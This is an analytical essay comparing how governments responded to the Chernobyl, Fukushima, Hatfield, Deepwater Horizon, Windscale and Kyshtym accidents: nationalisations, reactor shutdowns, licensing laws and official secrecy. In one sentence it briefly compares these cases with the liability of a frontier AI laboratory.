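A state utility dominated nuclear power in both Italy and France, so state ownership can't explain the difference between them. Links to weapons might account for France's persistence, but they don't explain much more, since Britain and the United States also had nuclear weapons and reactor building slowed or stopped in both. *The "go-stop-go" of Italian civil nuclear programs* claims that Superphénix, a French reactor that Italy helped finance, supplied plutonium while France was building its nuclear force. This is doubtful because French bombers carried nuclear weapons in the 1960s, and Superphénix first ran in 1985.

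Dependence on imported fuel explains Ukraine's reversal better than Italy's exit. Italy and France both imported most of their fuel but made opposite choices. The share of electricity a country already got from reactors seems to have mattered more. Italy could close its few plants and lose little of its electricity, whereas France would have lost most of its supply.

Party competition helped determine whether public fear turned into policy. In the Netherlands, the government indefinitely delayed a parliamentary debate on sites for two new plants. The CIA reported that Joop den Uyl, the Labour leader, who faced an election on May 21, then promised to cancel the plans. In Italy, campaigners could force a national vote by collecting signatures, and the Socialists, one of the governing parties, backed repeal. French voters had less choice, because the main parties of left and right both supported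 nuclear power.

Public opposition to new nuclear plants rose almost everywhere after the accident. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported polls, collected by the Worldwatch Institute, in which opposition rose from 65 to 83 percent in Britain and from 46 to 83 percent in West Germany. In France, 52 percent were opposed after the accident, but construction continued. Most of West Germany's reactors stayed in use until after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

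### Fallout as an explanation

Perhaps the countries that received the most fallout reacted most strongly. Sweden offers a good test because rain deposited far more radioactive material in some districts than in others. Mehic (2020), in *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout*, compared radioactive caesium in the ground with votes for the antinuclear Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988. After adjusting for earlier local views on nuclear power, he found that voters in areas with more fallout were more likely to support the Greens.

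Fallout explains national governments' responses much less well. Sweden received more fallout than Italy but closed no reactors for years, while Italy closed all of its reactors. The United States received very little, yet opposition to new plants there rose from 67 to 78 percent. About 70 percent of the fallout landed in Belarus, according to *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024). Ukraine, which was also badly contaminated, now gets more than half its electricity from reactors. According to a blog of the Kennan Institute, which studies the region, countries nearer the plant even seem less affected by the memory of the disaster. Contamination could win votes for an antinuclear party, but a government still had to decide whether it could do without the electricity.

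### Reactor building in 34 countries

Economists have seldom tried to measure how accidents affect reactor building. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) counted only a handful of statistical studies. Makarin, Qian and Wang have since made the most ambitious attempt, in a preliminary paper covering the 34 countries that have built a nuclear plant. They took reactor counts from the IAEA and used a standard index of political institutions for 1985 to class 15 of them as democracies. Those 15 countries had 294 of the world's 363 reactors that year.

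The basic equation is

$$y_{it} = \beta\,\text{Post}_t + \Gamma X_{it} + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the change in the number of operating reactors in country $i$ in year $t$, and $\text{Post}_t$ marks the years after Chernobyl. $X_{it}$ stands for controls such as income, $\gamma_i$ for each country's fixed characteristics, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ for everything left over. $\beta$ is therefore the average change in yearly growth after the accident.

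| Estimate of β (reactors per country per year) | No added controls | With income | With country trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 countries | −0.30 | −0.68 | −0.61 |
| 15 democracies | −0.70 | −1.19 | −1.01 |
| 19 other countries | 0.01 | −0.28 | −0.30 |

Every estimate except the 0.01 is statistically significant. The decline was much larger in democracies, though they also had more growth to lose. An earlier abstract, Qian's *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (2023), attributes the decline to longer construction delays and finds a bigger slowdown in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves.

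Makarin and colleagues argue that fossil-fuel interests used the accident against nuclear power, their competitor. In the 1986 US election cycle, campaign donations from fossil-fuel companies rose by about 40 percent relative to those from other companies. After Chernobyl, but not before it, members of Congress who received such money were more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, where the miners had lost a long strike the year before, members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions began making many more antinuclear speeches than their colleagues. They did not talk more about hospitals or clean water, so a general concern for public safety is an unlikely explanation.

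This evidence suggests but doesn't show that lobbying stopped reactors. The 40 percent estimate isn't statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Companies may also have given money to politicians who were already turning against nuclear power. The British speeches are even weaker evidence, because Parliament rarely voted on nuclear questions and a central board made most of the decisions.

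The larger problem is that the equation doesn't fully separate Chernobyl's effect from trends that began before 1986. It has no comparison group of countries unaffected by Chernobyl, so β also includes the effects of anything else that changed in the same period. The equation also counts reactors when they start operating, years after utilities order them. American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors by 1975, so fewer were bound to open from the late 1980s, regardless of Chernobyl. Including country trends only partly solves this, because a straight line poorly fits a boom followed by a collapse. The years after Chernobyl also include closures after Fukushima and the ordinary retirement of old plants.

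The researchers report a sudden drop in growth at the time of the accident, which a gradual decline in orders would not easily explain. They also say that the American fleet stopped growing after Chernobyl, but utilities were still finishing plants. The researchers count 90 American reactors in 1985, and the Energy Information Administration counted 112 in 1990, a larger difference than slight variations in counting method would explain. *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a post about the paper on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, goes too far in concluding that Chernobyl ended American construction. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* is more cautious and treats the accident as one factor among several.

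The same problem affects the paper's most striking figures. Makarin and colleagues multiply 0.301 by 34 countries and 38 years to get 389 missing reactors. From these they estimate that extra air pollution has caused the loss of 318 million years of life. The calculation assumes that reactor building would have continued at its earlier pace for decades, and they warn readers not to take the result literally.

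The study does support a difference between political systems after 1986, but this finding should be read with care. Countries keep their 1985 classification throughout, so Ukraine always counts as a non-democracy. The main Soviet halt came only as the country's politics opened up, which is consistent with the researchers' view that governments open to public pressure reacted more strongly.

### The five questions

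The Soviet state owned and ran Chernobyl, and its safety regulator had begun as a unit of the weapons ministry. There was no private company that could go bankrupt or challenge an order in court. The leadership dismissed officials and prosecuted plant staff, but it restricted the nuclear program only modestly until people outside the ministries could object.

Defence did not require the station's electricity, but the RBMK design had military origins. Shcherbina told the Politburo that its designers had relied on the record of "industrial" reactors, the Soviet term for those that made plutonium. The weapons ministry's prestige helped protect the design from criticism before the accident but did not save the plan to build more RBMKs afterward.

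While Chernobyl stood idle, the Soviet Union burned more coal, oil and gas at other power stations to replace the plant's electricity. The CIA estimated that national demand for fuel oil rose by only 1 or 2 percent. The main cost to the Soviet Union was the lost income from oil it could no longer export. Independent Ukraine had to buy its fuel, so the same substitutes were much harder to afford.

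Foreigners learned of the accident within days, so Soviet officials could not hide it as they had hidden a nuclear disaster in 1957. Soviet citizens learned much more slowly how bad it was and why it had happened. Much of the restriction came years later, when they could discuss the accident openly.

The Soviet state paid for the accident, and no one else in the country could have. CIA analysts found Soviet estimates of the cost ranging from 2 to 25 billion rubles. When the Soviet Union broke up, much of the cost passed to governments that had not chosen to build the reactor. Belarus spent 22 percent of its 1991 national budget on the accident's consequences.

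## Fukushima and Hatfield: private operators taken over by the state

A private company still owned Three Mile Island after its accident, and the Soviet state had owned Chernobyl all along. After two other accidents, the Hatfield rail crash in Britain in 2000 and the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in 2011, the state took control of what a private company had run. Both companies ran out of money while the public still needed their services, and neither did any defence work.

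### Fukushima and the shutdown of Japan's reactors

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake off north-eastern Japan cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the electricity grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators. Without power for cooling, three reactor cores melted. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. The plant belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), a private utility that supplied the Tokyo area.

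The rest of Japan's 54 reactors shut down without a law ordering them to close. Each had to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and local leaders would not agree to restarts, so by May 2012 none was running. Parliament abolished the old regulator, which was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Its independent successor, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, opened that September. The Japan News' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Reactor Restarts after Delay* (2026) reports that standards in force since 2013 require utilities to prepare better for earthquakes and tsunamis. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, another TEPCO plant, now has a seawall 15 metres above sea level, several backup power sources and devices to prevent hydrogen explosions.

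### How the state took control of TEPCO

A 1961 Japanese law makes a reactor's operator pay for all the damage from an accident, without limit and regardless of fault. The law exempts operators in exceptionally grave natural disasters, but the government would not apply the exemption to Fukushima. TEPCO's compulsory insurance for the plant came to only ¥120 billion.

TEPCO lost ¥1.25 trillion in the year to March 2011 and another ¥782 billion the next year, according to Eco-Business' *Tepco under state control as government gets shares for cash*, and its shares fell by about 94 percent. Compensation and cleanup caused about half of the second loss, as World Nuclear News' *Utilities reject calls to abandon nuclear* reports. TEPCO was also burning expensive fuel to replace the power from its idle reactors, which The Fiscal Times' *Japan to take over Tepco after Fukushima disaster* lists among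 the reasons it risked insolvency. The shutdown therefore helped push the company into state control.

An ordinary company with such debts would probably have gone bankrupt. But the law ranked TEPCO's bondholders ahead of the accident's victims, so a bankruptcy might have left the victims with little and put the government under pressure to compensate them. *Taxpayers, electricity users finance TEPCO bailout* reports that the ruling Democratic Party of Japan prevented a bankruptcy to avoid this responsibility. Tokyo also needed a constant supply of electricity, and no other company was ready to run TEPCO's power stations and lines.

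In September 2011 the government set up a public fund that gave TEPCO money to pay compensation claims. The money did not cover fuel or the work at the wrecked plant, so TEPCO's capital kept shrinking. On July 31, 2012, the fund paid ¥1 trillion, then about $12.5 billion, for new shares in the company.

The Japan Times' *Tepco to be nationalized on July 25 with 1 trillion transaction* (2012) describes the two kinds of preferred stock that TEPCO issued in the deal. One gave the fund 50.11 percent of the votes, enough to choose the board. The other had no votes, but the fund could convert it into ordinary shares and raise its stake to 75.84 percent. That would give the government more than two-thirds of the votes, enough to decide on mergers and other major matters alone. Japan Today's *TEPCO gets Y1 tril in public funds, putting it under gov't control* describes the conversion option as a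 way to impose stronger control if TEPCO failed to carry out reforms.

TEPCO's main creditors agreed to provide another ¥1 trillion. World Nuclear News' *Tepco gets government bail-out* puts total public money at about ¥3.5 trillion after the share purchase. TEPCO's board had already appointed a government-approved chairman and president, and the new chairman had led the fund's steering committee.

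This was nationalization, but the government presented it as a rescue and meant to own the company only until it recovered.

### TEPCO and the restarts since 2012

When the state took over TEPCO, industry minister Yukio Edano expected state control to last for a "considerably long period of time", and it has. In 2023 the government estimated the total cost of the accident at ¥23.4 trillion, including ¥9.2 trillion for compensation, ¥8 trillion for dismantling the plant and ¥4 trillion for decontaminating land. It plans to pay for the decontamination by selling its TEPCO shares at a profit, so it has a reason to keep them until the price is much higher.

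TEPCO must still find about ¥500 billion a year for compensation and decommissioning, according to *TEPCO May Give Outside Firms Majority Stake in Nonnuclear Biz* (2026), a Jiji Press report from December 2026. TEPCO was then considering a new holding company for its non-nuclear businesses, in which outside companies could own more than half. It was also considering giving the government a "golden share", which carries a veto over major decisions such as selling assets. If both plans go ahead, private investors could lead the parts of TEPCO that can grow, while the state would keep some influence over them without having to run them.

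State ownership did not get TEPCO's reactors running sooner. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulation Authority barred the company from operating Kashiwazaki-Kariwa because of security failures at the plant, and the ban lasted more than two years. State control did not protect TEPCO from an independent regulator, just as federal ownership had not protected the Tennessee Valley Authority. The governor of Niigata prefecture, where the plant stands, did not approve a restart until November 2025. When reactor No. 6 started up on January 21, 2026, it was the 15th in Japan to return to service and TEPCO's first. Utilities without a majority state owner had restarted the previous 14.

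The Japanese government has meanwhile turned back toward nuclear power. The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (2026) reports that the energy plan of February 2025 dropped an earlier aim to "reduce dependence" on nuclear power. The plan aims for it to supply 20 percent of the energy mix by fiscal 2040, up from less than 10 percent, which would require most of the country's 33 remaining reactors. TEPCO's electricity costs at least 10 percent more than that of two utilities in western Japan that have restarted more of their reactors.

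Restrictions from the accident remain. The Straits Times' *Japan's TEPCO restarts world's biggest nuclear plant* reports that the regulator paused its review of the Hamaoka plant because the owner, Chubu Electric, had falsified earthquake data. Storage space for used fuel is also a limit, though it has little to do with Fukushima. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, found that the used-fuel pools at three plants, including Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, will be full within five years.

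### Germany's opposite response

Germany closed its reactors because of the same accident, although the accident had not damaged them. In the autumn of 2010, Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years. Within days of the meltdowns, it ordered the oldest ones to shut for three months, and in the summer of 2011 parliament voted to end nuclear power by 2022. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

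The accident's effect was smaller than this suggests. An earlier government had passed a phase-out law in 2002 that would have closed the last reactors around the same time. After Fukushima, the government reversed a 2010 extension that might otherwise have kept some reactors open into the 2030s.

No German operator faced ruinous claims from victims, so the government had no failing company to rescue, and it restricted the industry without taking it over. The restriction also cost public money. The constitutional court ruled that the utilities were owed some compensation, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four of them about €2.4 billion.

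As with Chernobyl, national politics mattered more than the physical damage. Japan kept the option of nuclear power even though the accident happened there, while Germany, thousands of kilometres away, gave it up. Germany could also import electricity from its neighbours, but Japan had no power lines to other countries.

### The Hatfield crash

Railtrack owned Britain's railway tracks, signals, bridges and stations. The government had created the company when it broke up the state railway, British Rail, and sold almost all of Railtrack's shares in 1996. Separate companies ran the trains and paid Railtrack to use the tracks.

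On October 17, 2000, an express train derailed near Hatfield, north of London, killing four people and injuring 70. The Health and Safety Commission's *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* (2002) gives the immediate cause as a rail that broke and then shattered. Railtrack had known about the state of the track for about nine months, according to *Catastrophe came after company took its eye off the track* (Clement, 2001). It had scheduled a replacement for a date that fell months after the crash, according to *Remembering Hatfield* by RSSB, the rail industry's safety body.

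Railtrack feared that other rails had the same cracks but did not know which ones. The company had no register of its assets' condition, as the National Audit Office's *Network Rail* (2004) explains, and many of British Rail's engineers had left when private contractors took over maintenance. Railtrack therefore ordered trains to slow down wherever it suspected a problem. Clement counts 1,200 speed restrictions at the peak. On average, 88 percent of trains arrived on time before the crash and 77 percent afterwards.

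Railtrack imposed this slowdown itself, without a government order. Ministers and safety officials later thought the company had been too cautious, partly because its managers feared prosecution if another train crashed. A company can restrict itself severely after an accident when it doesn't know how much of its system is dangerous.

The disruption was expensive because Railtrack's contracts required it to compensate train companies for delays. In January 2001 it expected to spend £580 million on the recovery, including £400 million in compensation, according to the trade magazine Railway Gazette. By May the cost of the crash and its aftermath had risen to £733 million, according to the Irish Times' *Railtrack racks up £534m in losses*. Without that charge, Railtrack would have made a profit of roughly £200 million that year.

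### Railtrack's other debts

Railtrack could have survived one bad year, but in May 2001 it also announced that it would be £3.6 billion short of the money it needed to run and maintain the network until 2006. Its technical director attributed around £2 billion of this to what the company had learned about its assets since Hatfield, according to Railway Gazette. The crash forced Railtrack to find out how bad the condition of those assets already was, and a proper survey would have revealed much of the same cost without an accident.

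The government put less of the blame on the crash. The Department for Transport's October 2001 announcement, *Railtrack Placed in Administration*, put expected overspending at more than £2 billion over five years, excluding the costs of Hatfield. The minister had just refused to help the company and had an obvious interest in showing that it had failed on its own. But the National Audit Office, which is independent of ministers, also found that costs were rising before the crash. The worst case was the modernization of the West Coast line, whose expected cost had risen from an initial budget of £2.1 billion to about £8 billion by 2004.

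Railtrack would probably have needed another rescue even without Hatfield, but perhaps not so soon. The crash forced the company to pay at once for years of neglect. The number of deaths seems to have had little influence on the state's decision to take over. A collision near Paddington station in October 1999 had killed 31 people, and a public inquiry condemned Railtrack's "lamentable" failures, but the company stayed in private hands for two more years.

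### From Railtrack to Network Rail

The government already supplied about two-thirds of Railtrack's revenue, directly or through subsidies to the train companies. In April 2001 it agreed to bring forward £1.5 billion of future grants. On July 25 the chairman, John Robinson, told the transport secretary, Stephen Byers, that the position was much worse than he had thought. According to Byers's account in Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament, Railtrack's advisers saw restructuring, renationalization and receivership as the only options. The restructuring would have required the government to cover the company's costs plus a profit, and to suspend regulation for four years.

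Byers refused on October 5. Two days later the High Court put Railtrack into railway administration, a special form of insolvency, after hearing that the company would be £700 million short by December and £1.7 billion short by the following March. In an ordinary insolvency, creditors can have a company's assets sold to recover their money. Railway administrators had to keep the network running, so they could not sell anything the trains needed, as Railway Gazette explains. The government paid to keep the trains running.

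Railtrack's chief executive called this "renationalisation by the back door". Eric Pickles, speaking for the Conservative opposition, told the House of Commons that Railtrack was bankrupt "because the Government decided to make it so". Shareholders later sued, accusing Byers of manipulating events to avoid compensating them. They lost in 2005, when the judge in *Weir and others v Secretary of State for Transport and Another* held that a funder does not cause a company's insolvency by paying it only what it is owed.

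The ruling settles the legal point, but Pickles was partly right about the politics. When a company depends on public money, the government can choose when it fails by declining to pay more. It can then put a new structure in place without passing a law to nationalize the company, possibly at a lower price.

Byers wanted a private company without shareholders, and insisted that "This is not renationalisation." The new company, Network Rail, had 114 members from different interest groups instead of shareholders, and reinvested any surplus. It took over in October 2002, paying £500 million for Railtrack's shares and assuming £6.3 billion of its debt. The government's stated preference for this kind of company and the poor quality of Railtrack's data put off one possible rival, Swiftrail, so Network Rail made the only bid.

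The National Audit Office found that the Strategic Rail Authority, a public body, initially had few direct ways to influence Network Rail, although it would ultimately bear the company's losses. Network Rail later became fully public through an accounting decision. McLoughlin (2013), then transport secretary, announced that the national statistics office would class the company as part of central government under new European rules, which would add its debt of about £30 billion to the government's books. The change took effect in September 2014.

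The government now wants to go further with a bill to create Great British Railways, which would combine Network Rail with most passenger services in England, according to the trade association techUK. Burges Salmon's *The Railways Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still before Parliament in November 2026. Hatfield ended private ownership of the tracks, and no later government has restored it, though it would be a stretch to attribute this bill to a broken rail in 2000.

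### Why BP stayed private

TEPCO and Railtrack both faced costs they could not pay while providing a service that could not stop. Neither had a private rescuer willing to take on the whole risk, partly because nobody knew how large it was. An analyst quoted by Eco-Business on the day of TEPCO's takeover said he couldn't imagine what the cleanup would cost. Swiftrail could not get reliable figures for the condition of Railtrack's tracks.

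The *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill is a useful test because it was also a very expensive civilian accident. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the drilling rig killed 11 workers, and BP's well leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. In late May the US government imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. A judge blocked it in June, and officials issued a revised version in July and lifted it in October. They also broke up the agency responsible for offshore drilling, which had both collected revenue from oil companies and regulated their safety.

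Some people wanted the government to go further. Robert Reich, a former labour secretary, argued that it should put BP into temporary receivership and take direct charge of the work on the well. Federal officials supervised the response under existing law, but they relied on BP's equipment and engineers, and the company kept its business.

BP could pay. It promised $20 billion for claims, suspended its dividend and sold assets, and by 2018 it estimated the total cost at about $65 billion. American law capped its liability for economic damage at $75 million, but BP agreed not to rely on the cap.

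| | TEPCO | Railtrack | BP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it pay? | No | No, given its other debts | Yes |
| Could its service stop? | No | No | Yes, other companies could supply oil |
| Did it need public money? | Yes | Yes, even before the crash | No |
| Restriction | Long reactor shutdown, stricter standards | Mostly its own speed limits | Drilling moratorium, stricter rules |
| State control | Majority of votes | Insolvency, then a state-backed company | Temporary supervision of the spill response |

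BP differs from the other two on all of the first three counts, so we can't tell from its case which matters most. Three Mile Island helps a little, because its owner, GPU, supplied electricity as TEPCO did but stayed private. GPU's cleanup bill was small enough for others to share, which suggests that providing an essential service does not lead to a takeover unless the costs are also too large to share.

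Even the two together do not force a government to take over a company. The Californian utility PG&E went bankrupt in 2019 because of its liability for wildfires, and the state's governor threatened a public takeover. But the company agreed on a fixed settlement of $13.5 billion with the victims, about half of it in shares, and investors were willing to put in new money once they knew how much it owed. PG&E left bankruptcy in 2020, still privately owned.

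A frontier AI laboratory could easily cause more damage than it could pay for. It's less clear that the government would have to keep its service running, since many customers could switch to a rival's model. If they could, the government would have less reason to rescue the laboratory, and officials who wanted control of it would need some other legal power.

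## Windscale and Kyshtym, 1957: accidents in state plutonium plants

On September 29, 1957, a waste tank exploded at Mayak, a secret complex in the southern Urals, and on October 10 a reactor caught fire at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England. Both plants made plutonium for nuclear weapons, and both accidents released radioactive material. The accidents at Fukushima and Hatfield led states to take over private operators, but the state already ran Mayak and Windscale. Both governments kept making plutonium, though Britain permanently closed two reactors and soon began to license civil ones.

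### The fire at Windscale

Windscale belonged to the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, a state body that ran Britain's nuclear research and weapons work. Its two reactors, known as piles, generated no electricity. Each was a huge stack of graphite with uranium fuel in horizontal channels. Fans cooled the fuel by blowing air through the channels and out through tall chimneys.

Neutrons knock atoms in graphite out of place, and the displaced atoms store energy. If that energy comes out all at once, it can overheat the pile, so operators regularly warmed the graphite to release it slowly, a procedure called a Wigner release. In October 1957 the first warming seemed to fade too soon, and the operators heated Pile No. 1 again. According to Sun, an operator told investigators that they had done this several times before "with no serious ill effects".

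By October 10 the fuel was burning. Staff tried carbon dioxide, which did nothing, and put the fire out the next day by flooding the pile and shutting off the air. The official inquiry blamed the second heating. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the historian Lorna Arnold, who studied the declassified papers, found the precise cause still unclear.

Filters on the chimneys caught some of the radioactive dust but little of the iodine. At least 20,000 curies of iodine escaped, more than a thousand times as much as Three Mile Island released in 1979. Iodine settles on grass and passes through cows into milk, so it is most dangerous to children. The authorities banned milk from an area of 500 square kilometres, according to IOP Publishing's *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*. Nobody died in the fire. Later estimates of cancer deaths range from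 a few dozen to about 100, too few to detect among the cancers that would have occurred anyway.

### The report that Macmillan withheld

The Authority's chairman appointed Sir William Penney, who had led the design of Britain's atomic bomb, to investigate. Penney was a full member of the Authority, according to The National Archives. Of his three colleagues on the committee, one was deputy director of the Authority's research laboratory at Harwell and two were engineering professors. The Authority's secretary kept the committee's records.

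The committee sat from October 17 to 25, interviewed 37 people and examined 73 exhibits, according to the published record of its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. It then reported to the Authority's chairman. Members of the Authority told the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that the findings worried them, which suggests that the investigators didn't protect the organization even though they were close to it.

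Penney's report reached Macmillan just after he visited Washington. American law had kept most nuclear weapons information from Britain since 1946, and President Eisenhower had agreed to ask Congress to change the law. Macmillan wrote in his diary that publishing the report might put Congress's consent at risk. He told the Cabinet that publication would not be in the public interest, and officials worked hard to recover every copy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy*.

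On November 8 he gave Parliament a White Paper containing what he called "a less technical version". He assured Parliament that there was no evidence of significant harm "to any person, animal or property" (Hansard, 1957). He also mentioned "deficiencies in organisation" at the Authority and appointed Sir Alexander Fleck, an industrial chemist, to chair three committees on the technical and organizational lessons. Later that day, Britain exploded its first successful megaton-range hydrogen bomb over the Pacific.

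When the papers became public in January 1988, the Authority's secretary said the main concern had been how full disclosure would affect "the Americans' perception". But the same papers showed that a US atomic energy team had received information from the inquiry, so Macmillan was probably hiding the report more from Congress and the public than from American nuclear officials. Congress changed the law, and the two governments signed their agreement on July 3, 1958. They might well have signed it even if Macmillan had published the report, because the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik between the two accidents, giving Washington a strong reason to work with its allies.

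The secrecy outlasted that purpose by decades. In May 1986, soon after the Chernobyl disaster, an opposition member asked for the full report, and a minister referred him to the White Papers (Hansard, 1986).

### What closed and what kept running

The fire ruined Pile No. 1. Pile No. 2 was undamaged, but the Authority shut it down too and never restarted it, because making it safe would have cost too much. No regulator had the power to order either closure.

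Britain gave up the piles' dangerous design but expanded plutonium production. The Authority could do without the piles because it had already opened the first of a newer kind of reactor next door at Calder Hall. These reactors made plutonium for weapons, and the Authority sold the electricity they generated as a by-product. By 1960 it had eight, four at Calder Hall and four at Chapelcross in Scotland. They used carbon dioxide as the coolant, so air did not flow over the hot fuel.

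Macmillan told Parliament that the accident had "no bearing" on the safety of the civil power stations then under construction, because the piles were a military installation of an entirely different kind. This was largely true of the cooling system, and it also suited the government. Nuclear Engineering International's *UKAEA's first 50 years* records that the civil program "continued apace".

### The 1959 licensing law

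The most important new restriction applied to civil reactors. In February 1958 the government announced a system of licences and inspections, which Parliament enacted in the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act 1959. Nobody could build or run a reactor on land without a minister's licence, and the minister could attach safety conditions at every stage. Licence holders had to compensate anyone their radiation harmed, even if they had not been negligent, and to hold £5 million of insurance or other cover for each site. The government first proposed to accept claims for ten years after an accident. Lord Wilmot, speaking for the Labour opposition, objected that radiation injuries might take twenty years to appear, and the bill that reached the Commons allowed thirty.

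The Atomic Energy Authority needed no licence. Lord Mills, the minister of power, explained why (Hansard 1958). He said the Authority's work was mainly experimental, so inspectors would have to follow it daily and know as much as its own scientists. Without a much larger inspectorate, the work would be delayed and "hampered". He added that the Authority already had a legal duty to prevent radiation injuries and was carrying out Fleck's recommendations. Government departments were also exempt, because one department did not license another. The prime minister would merely direct the Authority to follow the new safety codes "so far as practicable".

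In the Commons, Reginald Maudling, the paymaster-general, defended the exemption by saying it was "rather pointless" to license the people who knew most about reactors (Hansard, 1959). Macmillan had admitted in 1957 that all the true experts worked under the Authority in one way or another, so outside expertise was hard to find. But the exemption left the Authority, which was responsible for the country's worst reactor accident, as the main judge of its own safety. Even the first chief inspector, Major-General S. W. Joslin, had worked there (Hansard, 1959).

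State ownership alone does not explain the exemption. The electricity boards were state-owned too, and Wilmot pointed out that they would be almost the only applicants for licences. Inspectors were still willing to restrict them. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* reports that inspectors stopped construction at Hartlepool in the early 1970s over the boiler design, and that the changes took nearly 18 months. Parliament let one part of the state restrict another, but exempted the part that made plutonium for bombs.

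Fuel processing, including the work at Windscale, stayed exempt until around 1970, when a separate state company took it over. The rest of the Authority lost its exemption in the 1990s, and the weapons plants at Aldermaston and Burghfield lost theirs in 1997.

It's also uncertain how much the fire contributed to the law. *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* treats the fire as the cause, but *UKAEA's first 50 years* says it hastened an independent inspectorate that had already been proposed. The second account fits Mills's speech better. He justified the bill by pointing to the power stations then being built and a new private research reactor, and cited the Windscale claims mainly to show that £5 million of cover would be ample. The inspectorate began work in 1960, according to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority.

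### The explosion at Mayak

Mayak made plutonium in reactors and dissolved the used fuel to extract it, which left intensely radioactive liquid waste. In its early years the plant poured much of this waste into the Techa River, and it later built storage tanks to stop that. Radioactive waste heats itself, so each tank needed constant cooling. The cooling on one tank failed and nobody repaired it. The liquid boiled away, and the remaining dry salts exploded with the force of at least 70 tons of TNT.

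The blast released about 20 million curies of radioactivity. Most fell close to the tank, but about a tenth drifted north-east in a plume about 300 kilometres long. The plume contaminated up to 20,000 square kilometres, most of it lightly. The accident is named after Kyshtym, a nearby town, because the closed city that served Mayak did not appear on maps.

According to Sky HISTORY, officials moved about 10,000 people out over the next two years without telling them exactly why. A local newspaper explained the strange glow in the sky as the northern lights. In 1968 the government turned almost 17,000 hectares of the worst-affected land into a nature reserve and barred the public from entering. The evacuations and the ban severely restricted the people who lived there, but they did not apply to the plant, whose reactors went on making plutonium for weapons for about thirty years.

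Mayak belonged to the same weapons ministry that later designed Chernobyl's reactors. Efim Slavsky became its minister in the summer before the Mayak explosion and still held the post in 1986. The Soviet government did not officially acknowledge the explosion until 1989.

### What the CIA knew

Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in Britain, gave the first detailed public account of the Kyshtym disaster, and Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) describes him as one of the first qualified scientists to write about it. When he mentioned it in a 1976 article, the chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story. Medvedev then found support for it in Soviet studies of contaminated lakes and wildlife that had omitted the source of the contamination.

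American intelligence began collecting reports soon after the explosion. The Black Vault, a website of declassified documents, describes a 1978 paper by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that quotes several of them. One, from May 1958, drew on conversations with Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels world's fair. Rabl (2012), in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957*, writes that informants and aerial photographs had given the CIA a clear picture of the accident by 1960. In his view, the agency kept quiet to protect the image of the nuclear industry and to avoid questions about Hanford, the American plutonium site in Washington state. He concludes that the CIA's silence helped Moscow keep the secret until 1989.

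The CIA's internal memo *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978) supports part of this. Advisers had suggested that the agency publish an unclassified account. Its scientific intelligence office recommended against it because Americans were arguing fiercely about nuclear power and waste storage, and the CIA might "get caught in the middle". This concern was for the agency itself, however, and the memo does not mention protecting the industry or Hanford.

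The memo also casts doubt on how well the CIA understood the accident. Its author thought Medvedev had greatly exaggerated, and called a massive explosion in a waste store, which is what had happened, "a scientifically incredible event". By then the agency had released some of its raw reports under the Freedom of Information Act, so information was already reaching the public in the West. The CIA had good evidence of a serious nuclear accident and chose not to explain it to the public, but 21 years later some of its own specialists still did not believe that a waste explosion had caused it.

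### Why plutonium production continued

| | Windscale | Kyshtym |
|---|---|---|
| Who owned and ran it? | The Atomic Energy Authority, a state body | The Soviet weapons ministry |
| Did defence need it? | Yes, for plutonium | Yes, for plutonium |
| Did substitutes exist? | Newer reactors could replace the piles | Other tanks could hold the waste; newer sites could not yet replace Mayak |
| Who learned of it, and when? | The public within days; the full findings in 1988 | The CIA within a few years; the Soviet public officially in 1989 |
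| Who paid? | The Authority, with claims under £100,000 | The Soviet state and the people it moved |

In both countries, the government that owned the plant also investigated the accident and needed the plutonium. A private owner might have closed a dangerous plant to avoid compensation claims, an independent investigator might have published the findings, and an ordinary customer could have bought elsewhere. Either government would have weakened its own arsenal by stopping production. The Soviet Union was trying to catch up with a much larger American stockpile. Britain wanted a hydrogen bomb before an international test ban could prevent it, and wanted Washington to see it as a competent partner.

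Compensation put little financial pressure on either government. British law made the Authority liable without limit, even for damage caused by an enemy attack, which was stricter than the rule for licence holders. But the farmers' claims were tiny compared with the cost of a weapons program, and the Authority could pay them from public funds.

Windscale helps show how much secrecy protected the plutonium program, because the public knew about the fire and the milk ban almost at once. There was still little demand to stop making plutonium. Hugh Gaitskell, the leader of the opposition, joined Macmillan in praising the Authority and asked only whether Fleck's reports would be published. Another Labour member worried about exports of British power stations. Neither had yet read the White Paper, let alone Penney's report, so a fuller account might have led to sharper questions. But the program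 had broad support for reasons unrelated to secrecy. The Authority also had replacement reactors ready, so even a public campaign against the piles would not necessarily have stopped plutonium production.

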